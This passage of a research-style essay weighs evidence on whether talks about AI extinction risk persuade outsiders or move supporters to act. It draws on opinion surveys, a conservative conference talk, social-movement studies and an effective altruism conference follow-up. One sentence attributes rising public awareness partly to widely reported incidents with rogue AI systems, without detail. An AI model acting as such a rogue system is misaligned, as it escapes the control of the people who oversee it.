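The test can't support such a strong conclusion. It measured preferences between messages, so one theme had to come last even if all six would have moved people. The researchers did not ask for opinions before and after, or check whether anyone signed anything. Their focus groups also cast doubt on the winning theme, because people who worried about their jobs rarely connected this with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Someone who signs a petition about jobs may also still think that human extinction from AI is absurd. Trippenbach and colleagues expect pressure over everyday harms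 to produce rules that reduce the larger risks too. They may be right, but their plan aims to win regulation without persuading people about AI risk.

People who read about extinction tend to raise their estimates of its likelihood. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes a 2023 study in which 500 American and Dutch adults read one article or watched one video. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. This increase was close to the average at Harvard but started from a far lower estimate. *AI X-risk in the News*, a follow-up on recent media coverage, found that an item from The Economist raised concern by more than 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and that trusted outlets seemed to have more effect than others.

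Like the Harvard survey, the 2023 study had no control group, and most participants could probably guess how the researchers hoped their answers would change.

A smaller pilot has the same weaknesses, but worse. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave 100 Americans one of four readings, each taking about three minutes, and then asked whether it had changed their concern about catastrophic risks from AI. Seventy-nine said they were more concerned, including 21 who were much more concerned. But Wilson did not ask how concerned they had been beforehand, the question had three answers for increased concern and only one for decreased concern, and 20 of the participants were Wilson's friends and family. A story about gradually losing control of AI scored highest, though the differences between the readings could easily be due to chance. Wilson also writes that it had been strikingly hard to get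 people to take catastrophic risks seriously in ordinary conversation, which is hard to reconcile with 79% reporting more concern after a three-minute reading.

Counterarguments may undo much of the effect. According to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written summary of a survey of about 570 people, arguments for AI risk raised estimates of the risk by only 1.3% on average. When counterarguments accompanied them, more people lowered their estimates than raised them. The summary is weak evidence, but outsiders will eventually hear counterarguments after a talk.

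Meanwhile, public awareness of AI risk has grown without much help from talks. The Existential Risk Observatory has repeatedly asked Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. The share who mentioned AI, robots or computers rose from 7% in December 2022 to 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025. It had reached 34% by late 2026, according to the organization's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*.

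The latest rise is larger than chance would easily produce in samples of 300, but the participants came from a paid online panel, and the author doesn't think the 34% means much by itself. Naming AI as a possible cause of extinction is also a weaker commitment than accepting that the risk is serious. The author suspects that rapid progress in AI and a summer of widely reported incidents with rogue systems caused the latest rise. If so, events may persuade many outsiders whom speakers never reach, and may make the rest more willing to listen.

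### A talk to national conservatives

In September 2025 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller gave a 15-minute talk warning about AI risk at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington, a meeting of the American nationalist right. About 1,200 people had registered, many of them Trump administration staff. Most AI safety campaigners lean left, and Miller thought they were ignoring allies in the party that held power.

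He introduced himself as a conservative, a patriot and a parent. He covered extinction first, but said that many people seem oddly unconcerned about it, so he spent most of his time on what would happen if humanity survived. He argued that superintelligence would ruin education, work, marriage and religion. He compared AI systems to immigrants who would take Americans' jobs and never assimilate, and called superintelligence a false god. He finished by asking for a worldwide shutdown of superintelligence development and a campaign to stigmatise the people building it.

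He said the talk went well. He got good questions, interest from conservative media and an interview with a contributor to Steve Bannon's programme *War Room*. Among people who already worried about AI, excerpts from a news report about the conference attracted little interest on the Effective Altruism Forum but started an argument on LessWrong.

When Geoffrey Miller posted the full text of his talk on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader was happy to see anyone warn conservatives about an AI takeover, but thought it would be disrespectful and manipulative for Miller to pretend to share their fear of atheism and genetic engineering. Miller replied that he had been an atheist for decades and was now agnostic, and that he accepted modest genetic selection but opposed replacing humanity with machines. Another reader, who doubts that AI will cause extinction, was glad Miller had given the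 talk but challenged his claim that the more people know about AI, the more they worry. Miller narrowed the claim to knowledge of AI risk and safety. The Harvard survey doesn't support even the narrower claim, because it found no such link before the talk.

Nobody surveyed the audience, so the talk's effect on opinion is unknown. Other speakers, including Senator Josh Hawley, also warned about AI at the conference, so many listeners may have arrived hostile to AI companies and left the same way, without giving extinction any more thought. A two-question survey at the door would have helped to distinguish hostility to AI companies from concern about extinction.

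The approach could also attach a party label to AI risk, and the campaign experiments show that contact persuades people best when they have no such label to guide them. A speaker who presents AI risk as a conservative cause may win over conservatives but make the next liberal audience harder to persuade. Presenting it as a progressive cause carries the same risk in reverse.

### What becomes of a changed opinion

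The Existential Risk Observatory and Wilson did not follow up with their participants, so their studies can't show whether anyone was still worried a month later. Most of the effect in the Slate Star Codex essay experiment remained after a month, but its participants were readers of a blog that had often discussed AI. For ordinary outsiders who hear one case for AI risk, the effect could last anywhere from almost no time to the three months seen in Miami.

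Even when persuasion lasts, it may not change policy. Harris cites a study of American policy decisions between 1980 and 1993, which found that when the public wanted to keep things as they were, the government did so 70% of the time. Campaigners on AI risk mostly want new laws, which require the government to act. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that around 60% of people tell pollsters they are concerned about losing control of AI, yet the public ranks AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. Politicians can safely ignore that concern if it doesn't affect how people vote.

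The link from persuasion to action is just as uncertain. In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues let participants donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, the researchers could not detect that people who had talked to a canvasser donated more than the others.

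Changing careers is a far bigger step than giving away a few pence, and nobody has measured how often a talk leads an outsider to take it. In one case, described in a comment on the 2023 study, someone from the Existential Risk Observatory recalled learning about the danger, or perhaps becoming convinced of it, at a talk by Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The talk caused the commenter some stress and led to work that they found meaningful. Nobody recorded how many other people in the audience carried on as before.

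## How agreement turns into participation in other movements

Most people who agree with a movement's aims do little or nothing for it. In surveys of 16 European countries between 2002 and 2010, about a quarter of people said they had signed a petition in the past year, but only 6% to 7% said they had joined a lawful demonstration, as Klandermans reports in *Collective Action* (2015). Even mass campaigns rarely draw more than a few per cent of a population. The case for giving talks to people who already agree depends on getting more of them to act, and sociologists have studied for decades why some supporters do while most don't.

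### Four steps to a Dutch demonstration

In their 1987 study of the Dutch demonstration against cruise missiles, Klandermans and Dirk Oegema divided participation into four steps: opposing the missiles, hearing from the campaign, deciding to go, and going. In their sample, 4% of people completed all four. *Reading Article Tables* (2014), a set of teaching slides, gives the share who got through each step. The table applies those shares to 1,000 people.

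| Step | Share who got through | People left | People lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed the missiles | 74% | 740 | 260 |
| Heard from the campaign | 79% | 585 | 155 |
| Intended to go | 17% | 99 | 486 |
| Went | 40% | 40 | 59 |

The campaign reached most of its sympathisers, but five in six of the people it reached did not intend to go to the demonstration. According to *Micromobilization*, sympathisers needed to know others who were going and to believe that the demonstration would push the Dutch government to work against the nuclear arms race, even if they didn't think it would stop the missiles. Six in ten of those who said they would go still stayed at home, for reasons such as illness or work.

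If the campaign had persuaded all 260 people who didn't oppose the missiles, and they had turned out at the same rate as existing opponents, turnout would have risen from 40 people to 54. Reaching every sympathiser would have raised it to 50, and doubling the share who intended to go, from 17% to 34%, would have raised it to 80. Converts would probably have been less keen than long-standing opponents, so 54 is likely an overestimate.

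Mobilisation works so well in this example because so many people already agreed. If only 20% had opposed the missiles, persuading everyone else could have multiplied turnout by five. In the 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed that AI extinction risk should be a global priority, close to the Dutch figure. But agreeing with one sentence in a poll may take less conviction than opposing missiles that are about to be stationed in your own country.

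### Friends, promises and excuses

Knowing people in the peace movement made a large difference to whether someone took part. In the figures from *Reading Article Tables*, nobody without a link to the movement took part. The rate was 7% among people with only formal links, such as contact from a peace organisation, 24% among people with only informal links, such as friends, relatives or neighbours, and 19% among people with both. It seems unlikely that contact from a peace group put people off, so the gap between 24% and 19% is probably due to chance. The figures may describe intentions rather than attendance, since *Micromobilization* presents the finding as being about who intended to go.

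Educated left-wing men were over-represented in the movement because of these networks, not because other people thought differently about the missiles. If AI safety groups recruit mainly through friends, they will probably keep recruiting people who resemble their current members, even if concern about AI is spread evenly across the population.

Friends also help people keep their promises. In a later study, Oegema and Klandermans followed people who intended to sign a petition against the missiles. Several months later, 18.2% had changed their minds and 14.8% of the others had not signed, so about 70% of the original group did sign. Only 40% of those who planned to attend the demonstration had gone, presumably because signing a petition takes much less time. The people who failed to sign tended to be less committed. Those who changed their minds also lacked support from the people around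 them, while those who never got round to signing had little contact with anyone who had signed.

Some sympathisers do nothing simply because they haven't heard of a group or nobody has asked them to join. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, residents formed a group to keep the plant shut and monitor the clean-up. Only 13% of the residents who shared those goals took part. When researchers asked the others why they hadn't, 26% said they had never heard of the group, 8% said nobody had invited them, and 18% said they were busy with their families or personal lives. Only 4% denied that the problem was serious.

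Telling people about the group and inviting them might have recruited some of the 34% who hadn't heard of it or hadn't been invited. This would achieve less at an effective altruism conference, where most people who worry about AI can already name several organisations working on it. The stated reasons may also be excuses, since it is easier to tell a researcher that nobody invited you than to admit you didn't make the effort.

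In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson argued that self-interested people let others do the work when everyone shares the benefit. A safe power plant, for example, benefits every resident, including those who did nothing to make it safe. The same is true of avoiding human extinction. Klandermans accepts that this helps explain why people don't take part, but objects that it can't explain why anyone does. People also join in to express their views, to vent their anger, or because they identify with a group and feel they should do their part. Some long-term activists know that others benefit from their work without helping, but carry on because they think nobody else will do it.

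### The volunteers who went to Mississippi

Changing careers takes much longer than attending a one-day march and carries more risk. A closer comparison is Freedom Summer, a 1964 campaign in which civil rights groups brought hundreds of volunteers, mostly white students from the North, to Mississippi to register Black voters. Members of the Ku Klux Klan murdered three civil rights workers there in June, just as the campaign was starting. The sociologist Doug McAdam later compared the application forms of 720 people who went with those of 241 who withdrew.

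The people who withdrew believed in the project about as much as the people who went. McAdam's book *Freedom Summer*, quoted in *Activism and social linkages* (Milan, 2017), describes the volunteers as "not appreciably more committed" than the no-shows. But the volunteers belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work, and had more and stronger ties to other people who were going. *Micromobilization* attributes the influence of such ties mostly to friends' approval and disapproval, and less to the information friends pass on.

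The applicants filled in the forms before the summer, so they couldn't have adjusted their answers to fit what they later did. But their friendships weren't randomly assigned, and people who knew other volunteers may also have been more determined in ways the forms didn't capture. All 961 had applied to spend a summer in danger, so nearly all must have been fairly committed. The comparison shows that commitment did little to distinguish the people who went from those who withdrew, but it may still have led them to apply.

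The volunteers also had few obligations. Only 22% had full-time jobs, and 70% of that group were teachers with the summer off, so about 7% of volunteers had full-time jobs that continued through the summer. Fewer than one in ten were married, and 2% had children. Nine in ten had already been active in a movement or civic organisation.

If people take up safety research in the same way, a 21-year-old whose two closest friends are applying to a research programme may be more likely to go than a 40-year-old with a mortgage who found the speaker more convincing. Ties may also help people stay active. Volunteers who were still active when McAdam wrote the book, more than 20 years later, had kept more links to organisations and to other activists. But staying active also helps people keep activist friends, so the links may partly be a result of the activism.

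### People who joined before they agreed

Both sides in the dispute over AI risk talks mostly assume that people agree first and act later. The sociologist Ziad Munson interviewed 132 leaders and activists in the American anti-abortion movement and found that many had acted before they agreed. According to Solomon's *Actions > Awareness*, an essay for climate activists, 23% supported abortion rights and another 20% were undecided when they attended their first event. Relationships and the feeling of belonging to something larger helped form their beliefs. Many were at a turning point in their lives, having just left college, moved to a new city, started a family or retired.

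*Micromobilization* describes a similar pattern among 34 women activists, of whom only eight had become involved on their own initiative. Family, friends or partners had recruited the other 26. Many of the women said they joined because their beliefs had changed, but for most of them the change came after they met people in the movement.

Solomon tells the story of a conservative brother who had just arrived in Vermont and knew nobody there. Solomon took him to a meeting where activists were planning to disrupt a talk by a Shell executive. They needed someone to film it and asked him, and he agreed enthusiastically. Years later he still listened to conservative radio but firmly opposed fracking. Nobody at the meeting had tried to persuade him. But he had a sibling in the group, and his views changed on only one issue.

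Munson's figures depend on what activists remembered about their own past opinions, sometimes after years in the movement. The true share who began unconvinced could be higher than 43% if people with strong convictions forgot that they ever thought otherwise, or lower if they exaggerated how much their views had changed to make a better story.

Interviews with activists also leave out the people who came once and never returned. Suppose 1,000 unconvinced people and 100 sympathisers attend a first event, and 43 of the unconvinced and 57 of the sympathisers become activists. A researcher who interviews those 100 activists will find that 43% started out unconvinced, even though sympathisers were about 13 times as likely as unconvinced people to become activists. Munson's findings show that people can join before they agree, but not that inviting unconvinced people is an efficient way to recruit.

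In the simple model of persuasion and recruitment, outsiders take up the work only after they are convinced. If some join before then, the model undervalues talks to outsiders. Joining before being convinced seems unlikely for a career devoted to preventing extinction, but less unlikely for a first research project, because an engineer can enjoy studying how neural networks work without expecting them to kill anyone.

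### Recruiting people who recruit others

The political scientist Hahrie Han distinguishes mobilising, which means asking many people to do something small, from organising, which means developing people who go on to recruit others. Klandermans's "action mobilisation" covers both. A speaker who asks 200 listeners to email a legislator is mobilising in Han's sense, while one who spends the next month teaching two of them to run a local group is organising.

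A hypothetical example shows how much a movement's growth depends on keeping its organisers. Suppose those two listeners become organisers, and every organiser trains two more each year. After three years there are 54 organisers if nobody leaves, but only about seven if half of them quit at the end of each year.

Han and Barnett-Loro (2018), in *To Support a Stronger Climate Movement, Focus Research on Building Collective Power*, argue that having more activists doesn't reliably give a movement more power. Climate marches in 2014 and 2017 drew hundreds of thousands of Americans, but these and other large protests won only short-lived victories. Han and Barnett-Loro cite research in which an advocacy group's relationships with decision-makers predicted large policy changes better than its lobbying money, campaign donations or number of members did.

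Their main example of successful organising is the National Rifle Association (NRA). Polls show strong support for stricter gun laws, and wealthy donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars campaigning for them, yet the NRA has been more effective. It supported some regulation as recently as the early 1970s, but then hardliners took over. They offered gun owners benefits, appealed to their identity as gun owners, and built a network of local relationships. The NRA's leaders could then repeatedly deliver these gun owners' support to Republican politicians.

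The NRA is a single example, which Han and Barnett-Loro chose because it succeeded. It also had advantages that AI risk campaigners lack. Gun owners already share a hobby and places to practise it. The NRA mostly defends existing law, and American governments are more likely to do what the public wants when the public wants no change. The example is weaker evidence that AI risk campaigners could copy the NRA's method than that local relationships can sustain a movement for decades.

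Movements can also use existing relationships. Early civil rights organisations struggled to organise widespread protest because they had no mass base among Black Americans. In the 1955 bus boycott in Montgomery, Alabama, local ministers supplied one. *Micromobilization* describes how regular church meetings became mass meetings, where people joined committees, gave money and heard news that local radio and television refused to broadcast. The ministers were speaking to their own congregations, whose members already knew one another, met every week and had a finance committee.

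Klandermans warns that the leaders of a borrowed network may use the campaign for their own purposes, or refuse to cooperate and make it harder for their members to join. A new network takes more effort to build but is more reliable. Klandermans adds that once a network has enough activists to maintain it, each additional one contributes much less. If this holds for AI safety groups, a recruit contributes much less in a city with 50 active organisers than in one with none.

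### How protest spread in 2020

The protests that followed George Floyd's murder by Minneapolis police in May 2020 spread differently. From June to December, researchers on the COVID States Project, a large American survey about life during the pandemic, asked people whether they had attended a Black Lives Matter protest, why, and whom they had talked to about it. They compared more than 5,000 protesters with more than 100,000 other people. About 4.5% of American adults, or more than ten million people, had taken part.

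Acquaintances brought more people to the protests than close friends and family did. Personal invitations usually came from someone close to the protester, but far more protesters said they had come because of posts on social media, where people mostly see what acquaintances share. First-time protesters also didn't need to know anyone who had attended earlier protests against racism or police violence. Knowing victims of racism or police violence was just as effective, whether or not those victims had protested. Among people who weren't Black, having Black friends or living in a mixed neighbourhood made protesting more likely.

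These findings are a problem for a strategy that relies on committed supporters alone. If a speaker talks only to people whose friends are all in AI safety, the message may circulate among the same few hundred people. Someone who belongs to a union, a church or a parents' association may spread it much further, even if they are less committed and know fewer of the arguments.

However, the protests had advantages that AI risk lacks. Millions of people had seen a video of the murder, and many knew someone who could describe their own treatment by the police, whereas no one has experienced human extinction. Pandemic closures also gave many people free time and kept them on their phones. The participants came from paid online panels and gave their own reasons for attending, though people may not always know what moved them.

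The results are compatible with those from Freedom Summer. A post from an acquaintance may be enough to get somebody to a one-day march across town, while spending a summer in Mississippi required close friends who were going too. But the two studies are 56 years apart, and social media didn't exist at the time of the earlier one, so differences in how much participants had to give up may not fully explain the results.

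### What a lecture can supply

A speaker can tell supporters about a particular event or group and invite them to it, which would have helped some of the sympathisers near Three Mile Island. A lecture can also make action seem worthwhile. Klandermans writes that organisers do this by pointing to past successes, powerful allies and large turnouts. A speaker on AI could mention the 112 British lawmakers who backed ControlAI's campaign and explain what another hundred might change. People who expect a low turnout tend to stay at home, so an organiser who books a hall for 500 and fills 40 seats may reduce turnout at later events.

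A talk's emotional effect also matters, because in Klandermans's account anger moves people to protest, while fear tends to make them hold back. In a study of migrants by Klandermans and colleagues, people who felt able to make a difference were angrier and less afraid. An AI risk talk that describes extinction vividly but offers nothing to do about it could leave believers more frightened and less active. None of the research on these movements randomly assigned people to hear a speech, so experiments on the after-effects of gatherings are a better test of that worry.

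A lecture provides almost none of the personal ties that mattered in the Netherlands and Mississippi. It doesn't give listeners a roommate who is also taking part, and a speaker who leaves the next morning can't remind them of a promise. A speaker also can't free up listeners' summers, but can choose audiences who have the summer free.

The Dutch figures give a rough idea of how much these limits reduce turnout. Suppose a speaker asks 180 believers to join a march. If 17% decide to go and 40% of those do, about 12 people turn up. If a better speech doubles the share who decide to go, about 24 turn up. If a local organiser instead pairs listeners up after the ordinary speech and phones them the day before the march, and this raises the share who follow through to the 70% seen in the petition study, about 21 turn up. With both the better speech and the organiser's work, about 43 do. An audience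 that chose to attend would probably do better than the Dutch public at every stage, and nobody has tested whether phone calls would have so large an effect. But in this example the organiser adds nearly as many marchers as a much better speech does, and a group can make the phone calls after every talk, whoever the speaker is.

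## What gatherings of supporters change afterwards

Supporters who attend a conference or a march are often more active a year later than those who stayed home, but they were probably more committed to begin with. One small study with a comparison group looked at an effective altruism conference, a setting similar to that of many AI risk talks. Studies of protests in Hong Kong and the United States are larger and better designed, but a protest is less like a talk than a conference is.

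### A conference in Melbourne

EAGx conferences are local effective altruism events that volunteers and other independent organisers run with support from the Centre for Effective Altruism. The organisers of the Australian one, held in Melbourne in September 2023, accepted about 300 people. They surveyed attendees shortly before it began and again six months later, and sent the same surveys to non-attendees, mostly from the movement's Australian mailing list. Thirty-eight attendees and 40 non-attendees answered both surveys.

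The organisers asked 20 questions with numerical answers. They deliberately didn't ask what people thought of the conference, because people who enjoy an event tend to say that it changed them. Four questions were about how many of the movement's events people had attended in the past six months, how many of its members they knew well enough to ask a favour, how much they had donated, and how important its principles were in their lives. Eight were about how much priority various causes should get, including AI risk. The other eight were about how recently people had done things such as reading the movement's forum, telling someone new about its ideas or applying for a job at one of its organisations.

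The organisers analysed the answers using difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups changed over the same period. If attendees gained three friends and non-attendees gained one, the estimated effect of the conference is two friends, assuming both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

Only donations differed significantly. Attendees gave 43 Australian dollars more than before, while non-attendees gave 1,263 dollars less. The organisers thought the difference was spurious. Some people donate once a year, just before Australia's tax year ends in June. The first survey covered a period that included June and the second didn't, so these donors seemed to have stopped giving. Without the three largest donors in the comparison group, most of the gap disappeared. There were also 20 measures, so if they were independent and the conference had no effect, there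 would be about an 8% chance of at least one gap this unlikely.

On the other 19 measures, neither group changed much. For most of these measures, the organisers could rule out an effect larger than about 20%. This is evidence that a typical attendee does not do much more afterwards. The people who missed the conference were about as involved six months later as before, which is some evidence that supporters do not drift away without regular gatherings.

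### What the Melbourne study could have missed

The study was small. Researchers who survey the movement estimated that it had about a 23% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 on its rating scales. It would have needed about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance. A difference of that size would be worthwhile, since it could mean, for example, that one attendee in five went from reading the forum every few weeks to reading it every few days.

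The two groups also differed from the start. Attendees had been to 5.7 events in the previous six months, compared with 3.1 for non-attendees, and knew 12.9 people they could ask for a favour, compared with 4.9. The organisers suspected that the attendees were younger and included more students, but they hadn't asked anyone's age. Difference-in-differences allows groups to start at different levels, but it assumes that both would have changed by the same amount if nobody had attended.

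The study may have missed a real benefit, and one of the organisers thought the most plausible way was that the conference kept attendees from losing interest. People might sign up for a conference when they are unusually enthusiastic, and then gradually lose interest. If the conference prevented this, attendees would look the same in both surveys even though it had done some good.

Repeat attendance causes a similar problem. Someone who goes every year may already have been benefiting from the last conference when they answered the first survey. The organisers replied that if the benefits fade within months, people should still be more active just after a conference than just before the next one. If the benefits last for years, they should be visible among first-time attendees, but the survey had no question to identify them. One commenter said that their first EAGx led them into a career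 in community building, and that a later conference in London affected their career much less.

About 42% of the people in each group who answered the first survey didn't answer the second. The organisers guessed that the attendees who dropped out were the ones the conference had affected least. But some may have had no time for a survey because they had just started a demanding job.

Some attendees had little room to become more involved, because they already gave a tenth of their income, worked for one of the movement's organisations and went to every event they could. Such people can still do more good by changing what they work on. One commenter had been donating half their income and helping to run a local group, then left to work on preventing pandemics. They said they would probably refuse an offer to go back even if they could donate five times as much as before. They credited the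 change to discussions with others in the movement, though not to a particular conference. A survey of how often people read the forum would hardly detect such a change.

Career changes are probably too rare for a study of this size to detect. If a conference leads one attendee in fifty to change careers, a random sample of 38 attendees has a 46% chance of including none of them. Suppose that 1% of supporters would start working on AI risk in a given year anyway, and that a conference raises this to 3%. Researchers would need nearly 800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

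A member of the Centre for Effective Altruism's events team made a similar point in reply. The team welcomed the result as evidence against its frequent claim that its events change people's attitudes and behaviour. But it didn't expect to change its approach, because it mainly wants attendees to find new jobs, opportunities and collaborators, and it thinks much of the value comes from a few cases. This may well be right, and the study can't refute it. However, an organisation that relies on a few cases should be able to find them and check whether those people would have changed careers anyway.

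### How organisers measure success

For years the Centre mainly counted connections. It defined a new connection as someone an attendee would feel comfortable asking for a favour, and multiplied the average number reported by the number of attendees. At its 2021 London conference, about 900 people came in person and reported an average of 10.2 new connections, while 630 took part online and reported an average of 2.4, for a total of about 10,700. Nearly three-quarters of the in-person attendees answered the survey, so the count doesn't depend on a few enthusiasts.

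How long the connections last is less clear. The Melbourne survey included almost the same question, and attendees began with an average of 12.9 people they could ask for a favour. If they had each gained ten more and kept them, the average six months later would have been about 23, but the organisers found no significant rise compared with non-attendees. Melbourne's attendees may have made fewer connections than London's, and new contacts may have replaced old ones. People can also more easily imagine asking someone for a favour on the last day of a conference than half a year later.

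One critic objected that the count of connections measures quantity, not quality. A conference can double its total by admitting many more students, who then mostly meet each other and have more trouble finding the experienced people they hoped to meet. The Centre's staff largely agreed and said they were working on ways to count only the connections that lead to something.

The more recent figures are mostly about attendance, cost and satisfaction. *A reflection on EA Global London* reports that the 2025 conference, the largest so far, had a net cost of about $850 per attendee. On average, 523 people rated their likelihood of recommending it at 9.07 out of 10. The cost per recruit would be about $42,500 if the conference led one attendee in fifty to take up serious work on AI risk, and about $425,000 if it led one in five hundred to do so. Attendees could have been equally satisfied in either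 case, so the ratings don't help estimate how many took up such work.

*CEA is growing again*, a February 2026 post by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), reports that participation in its programmes grew by 20% to 25% in 2025, against a target of 7.5% to 10%. A reader asked whether CEA had considered measuring its effect on careers and donations. A new CEA staff member replied that this was a top priority but that they were still learning the job.

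### A year after a march in Hong Kong

People who have marched once are more likely to march again, but this could be because committed people go every time. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2021) tested whether going to one march makes people more likely to go to the next. They studied Hong Kong's marches for democratic rights, which were held every 1 July, the anniversary of the territory's return to China.

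The researchers randomly chose students at a Hong Kong university and offered them 350 Hong Kong dollars, about 45 US dollars, to help estimate the size of the crowd at the 2017 march. The task took five minutes, but students had to be at the march to do it. Other students got a similar offer to count people in metro stations a week later, which let the researchers check that the money alone didn't affect who marched.

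Of the 849 students who completed every survey, about 1% of those not offered payment marched in 2017. The offer raised turnout by about ten percentage points. A year later, when nobody was offered payment, 2.5% of the students who had never received the offer marched. Turnout was about five points higher among those who had received it, so about half the original effect remained.

The researchers also varied how many of a student's classmates received the offer. They divided the students into 98 groups, mostly by subject and year of study. The table compares students who received the offer with others in the same group.

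| Share of the group who received the offer | Effect on turnout in 2017 (points) | Effect on turnout in 2018 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| At most one student | +13.3 | −3.3 |
| Half | +10.5 | +2.9 |
| Three-quarters | +10.5 | +8.4 |

In 2017 the payment worked about equally well in all the groups. In 2018 only students whose classmates had also received the offer were more likely to march. The first row is based on at most about 20 students, so the apparent fall in 2018 may be due to chance.

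Friendship is the most likely explanation. Students who received the offer along with many classmates were more likely to say later that they had formed new or closer friendships with politically active people. Among these students, more than 40% of those who planned to march in 2018 did so, a far higher share than in any other group. Their political opinions showed no clear change that could explain the pattern. Having politically active classmates wasn't enough either, because students in the same groups who hadn't received the offer were no more likely to march in 2018. It seems to have mattered that the students had gone to the first march at the same time.

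These results depend on a small number of people. About 380 students received the offer, so the five-point increase in 2018 means roughly 19 extra marchers. The researchers asked about friendships only after the second march, so some friendships may have begun there. Most of the students had not been regular protesters, and committed supporters might have been affected less because they would have gone to the second march anyway.

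### Rain on the Tea Party

The Tea Party was a conservative American movement that opposed the Obama administration's spending and taxes. On 15 April 2009, between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended its first large rallies, in more than 500 places. Places with big rallies later voted more heavily for Republicans, but they may already have been more conservative.

Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, used the weather to get around this problem. They compared counties where it rained on the day of the rallies with drier counties where rain in April was about equally likely. Whether it rains on a given day is mostly luck, and the two groups had voted similarly in the past. Rain roughly halved attendance, so any later difference between the groups was probably due to the rallies.

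| Measure | Places where it stayed dry, compared with places where it rained |
|---|---|
| Local Tea Party organisers in mid-2010 | About 13% more |
| Attendance at the next year's rallies | About twice as high |
| Donations to one Tea Party fund in 2010 | About 14% higher |
| Share of people strongly supporting the movement in October 2010 | About 6 points higher |
| Republican votes for the House of Representatives in 2010 | About 7% more |

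The researchers also repeated their analysis with rainfall on other dates between 1980 and 2008, and none produced as large an overall effect. *Do Protests Work?*, a critical review of the research on protests, included the study because the weather made it a natural experiment, and left out two others that had only found a correlation between protests and votes.

Each extra protester seems to have produced about 12 extra Republican votes, with a margin of error from about 4 to 21. A protester has only one vote, so most of the extra votes must have come from people who weren't at the rallies. Some may have heard about the movement from newspapers, which ran 20% to 25% fewer articles about it that week in places where it had rained. Others may have met local organisers. Madestam and colleagues cite interviews showing that local Tea Party groups were often started by people who had first met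 at a rally or another protest.

Rain may also have made the rallies less enjoyable, so attendance may not explain the whole effect. People who stood in the rain might have been less inclined to come back or to talk to strangers. In that case, organisers can't assume that doubling a crowd would have the same effect as a dry day. But the study is good evidence that one successful gathering can help a movement for at least 18 months.

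### When other people's plans keep someone at home

Telling supporters how many others are joining in can backfire, though speakers often do it to encourage them. Before the 2016 march in Hong Kong, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, asked university students whether they planned to go and how many of the other students in the study they thought planned to. The true figure was 17%. The day before the march, the researchers shared this figure with about two-thirds of the students, chosen at random.

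Most of the 1,234 students had underestimated how many people were planning to march, by about nine points on average. Learning the true figure made them expect a larger turnout and made them less likely to march. Students who had guessed much too high became more likely to march after learning it.

Cantoni and colleagues suggest three reasons. Some students may have felt that a large march could manage without them. Some may have worried about the police, since students thought a crackdown was more likely if the crowd was large. And some may have wanted to show their commitment, which is easier in a small march than a large one. The researchers think this pattern is most likely in long-running movements under governments that allow some protest. People may be much more willing to join a large crowd when a single protest will either bring down a dictator or be crushed.

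One of the two Hong Kong experiments found that people came when their classmates did, while the other found that they stayed away when they expected more people. Bursztyn and colleagues, several of whom worked on both experiments, explain this apparent conflict by arguing that a friend makes a march more enjoyable and easier to get to, while thousands of strangers make one more person seem less necessary.

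Knowing that others support the cause may also encourage some people to act on AI risk and discourage others. An employee who is afraid to be the only one criticising a company's plans has good reason to speak once colleagues promise to join in. But a student who hears that hundreds of talented researchers already work on safety may decide that the field doesn't need another. A speaker who wants recruits should perhaps talk less about the size of the field and more about the work nobody is doing yet. The speaker could then introduce the student to two people from the same university who are applying for the same programme.

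### How far a lecture resembles a march

The gatherings with lasting effects brought in many newcomers, who could easily see other participants again. The Hong Kong students had classes together, and the Tea Party's supporters could form groups in their own counties. Both movements also held another event on the same date a year later. In Melbourne, most attendees who answered the surveys were already well connected, and many may have lived far apart.

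The size of the studies could also explain some of the contrast. If the Hong Kong experiment had included only 38 people, like the Melbourne study, its five-point rise would have meant about two extra marchers, which the researchers could not have told apart from chance. So the protest studies don't show that marches work and conferences don't.

Unlike a lecture audience, people who join a march have already done something for the cause, and the Hong Kong study measured whether they marched again. Listening to a lecture may make people more likely to attend another one without making them any more likely to phone a legislator. Lectures also don't usually attract reporters or show politicians how many people care. We can therefore learn very little from the extra Republican votes in 2010 about what a talk to believers could achieve. A workshop where people draft letters to their representatives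 or begin a research project together is more like a march.

Friendship is the effect most likely to carry over from marches to lectures, since people can meet at both. If the Hong Kong pattern holds, an organiser with 15 free places at a weekend event on AI safety should offer them all to students in one department rather than to one student at each of 15 universities, because students in the same department can keep meeting afterwards. The disadvantage is that news of the event would reach fewer circles of friends.

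None of these studies tested whether a frightening talk leaves supporters less active. The Melbourne attendees didn't become noticeably less involved, but the conference covered many subjects besides AI, and most of those subjects are less frightening than extinction.

Organisers of AI risk talks could get better evidence at little expense. The Melbourne organisers suggested that a larger conference could admit some borderline applicants at random and follow up everyone in the draw. Others objected that borderline applicants may gain less than the people a conference most wants, and that rejection might put them off the movement. Both problems are smaller for a public lecture, because anyone can sign up and missing it is only a small disappointment. If 300 people want to come to a hall that seats 200, the organisers can draw lots for the seats and ask all 300 a year later what they are working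 on. Eight such lectures would be enough to detect a rise from 1% to 3% in the share who had taken up work on AI risk, if most people replied.

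## What the AI safety field is short of

A talk that leads one more listener to work on AI risk helps only if the field can use that person. One capable recruit is worth a great deal if organisations have money and open jobs but nobody able to do them. But if hundreds of people already apply for each job, another keen beginner may add almost nothing, and the speaker might do more good by trying to win political support.

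### Skilled people

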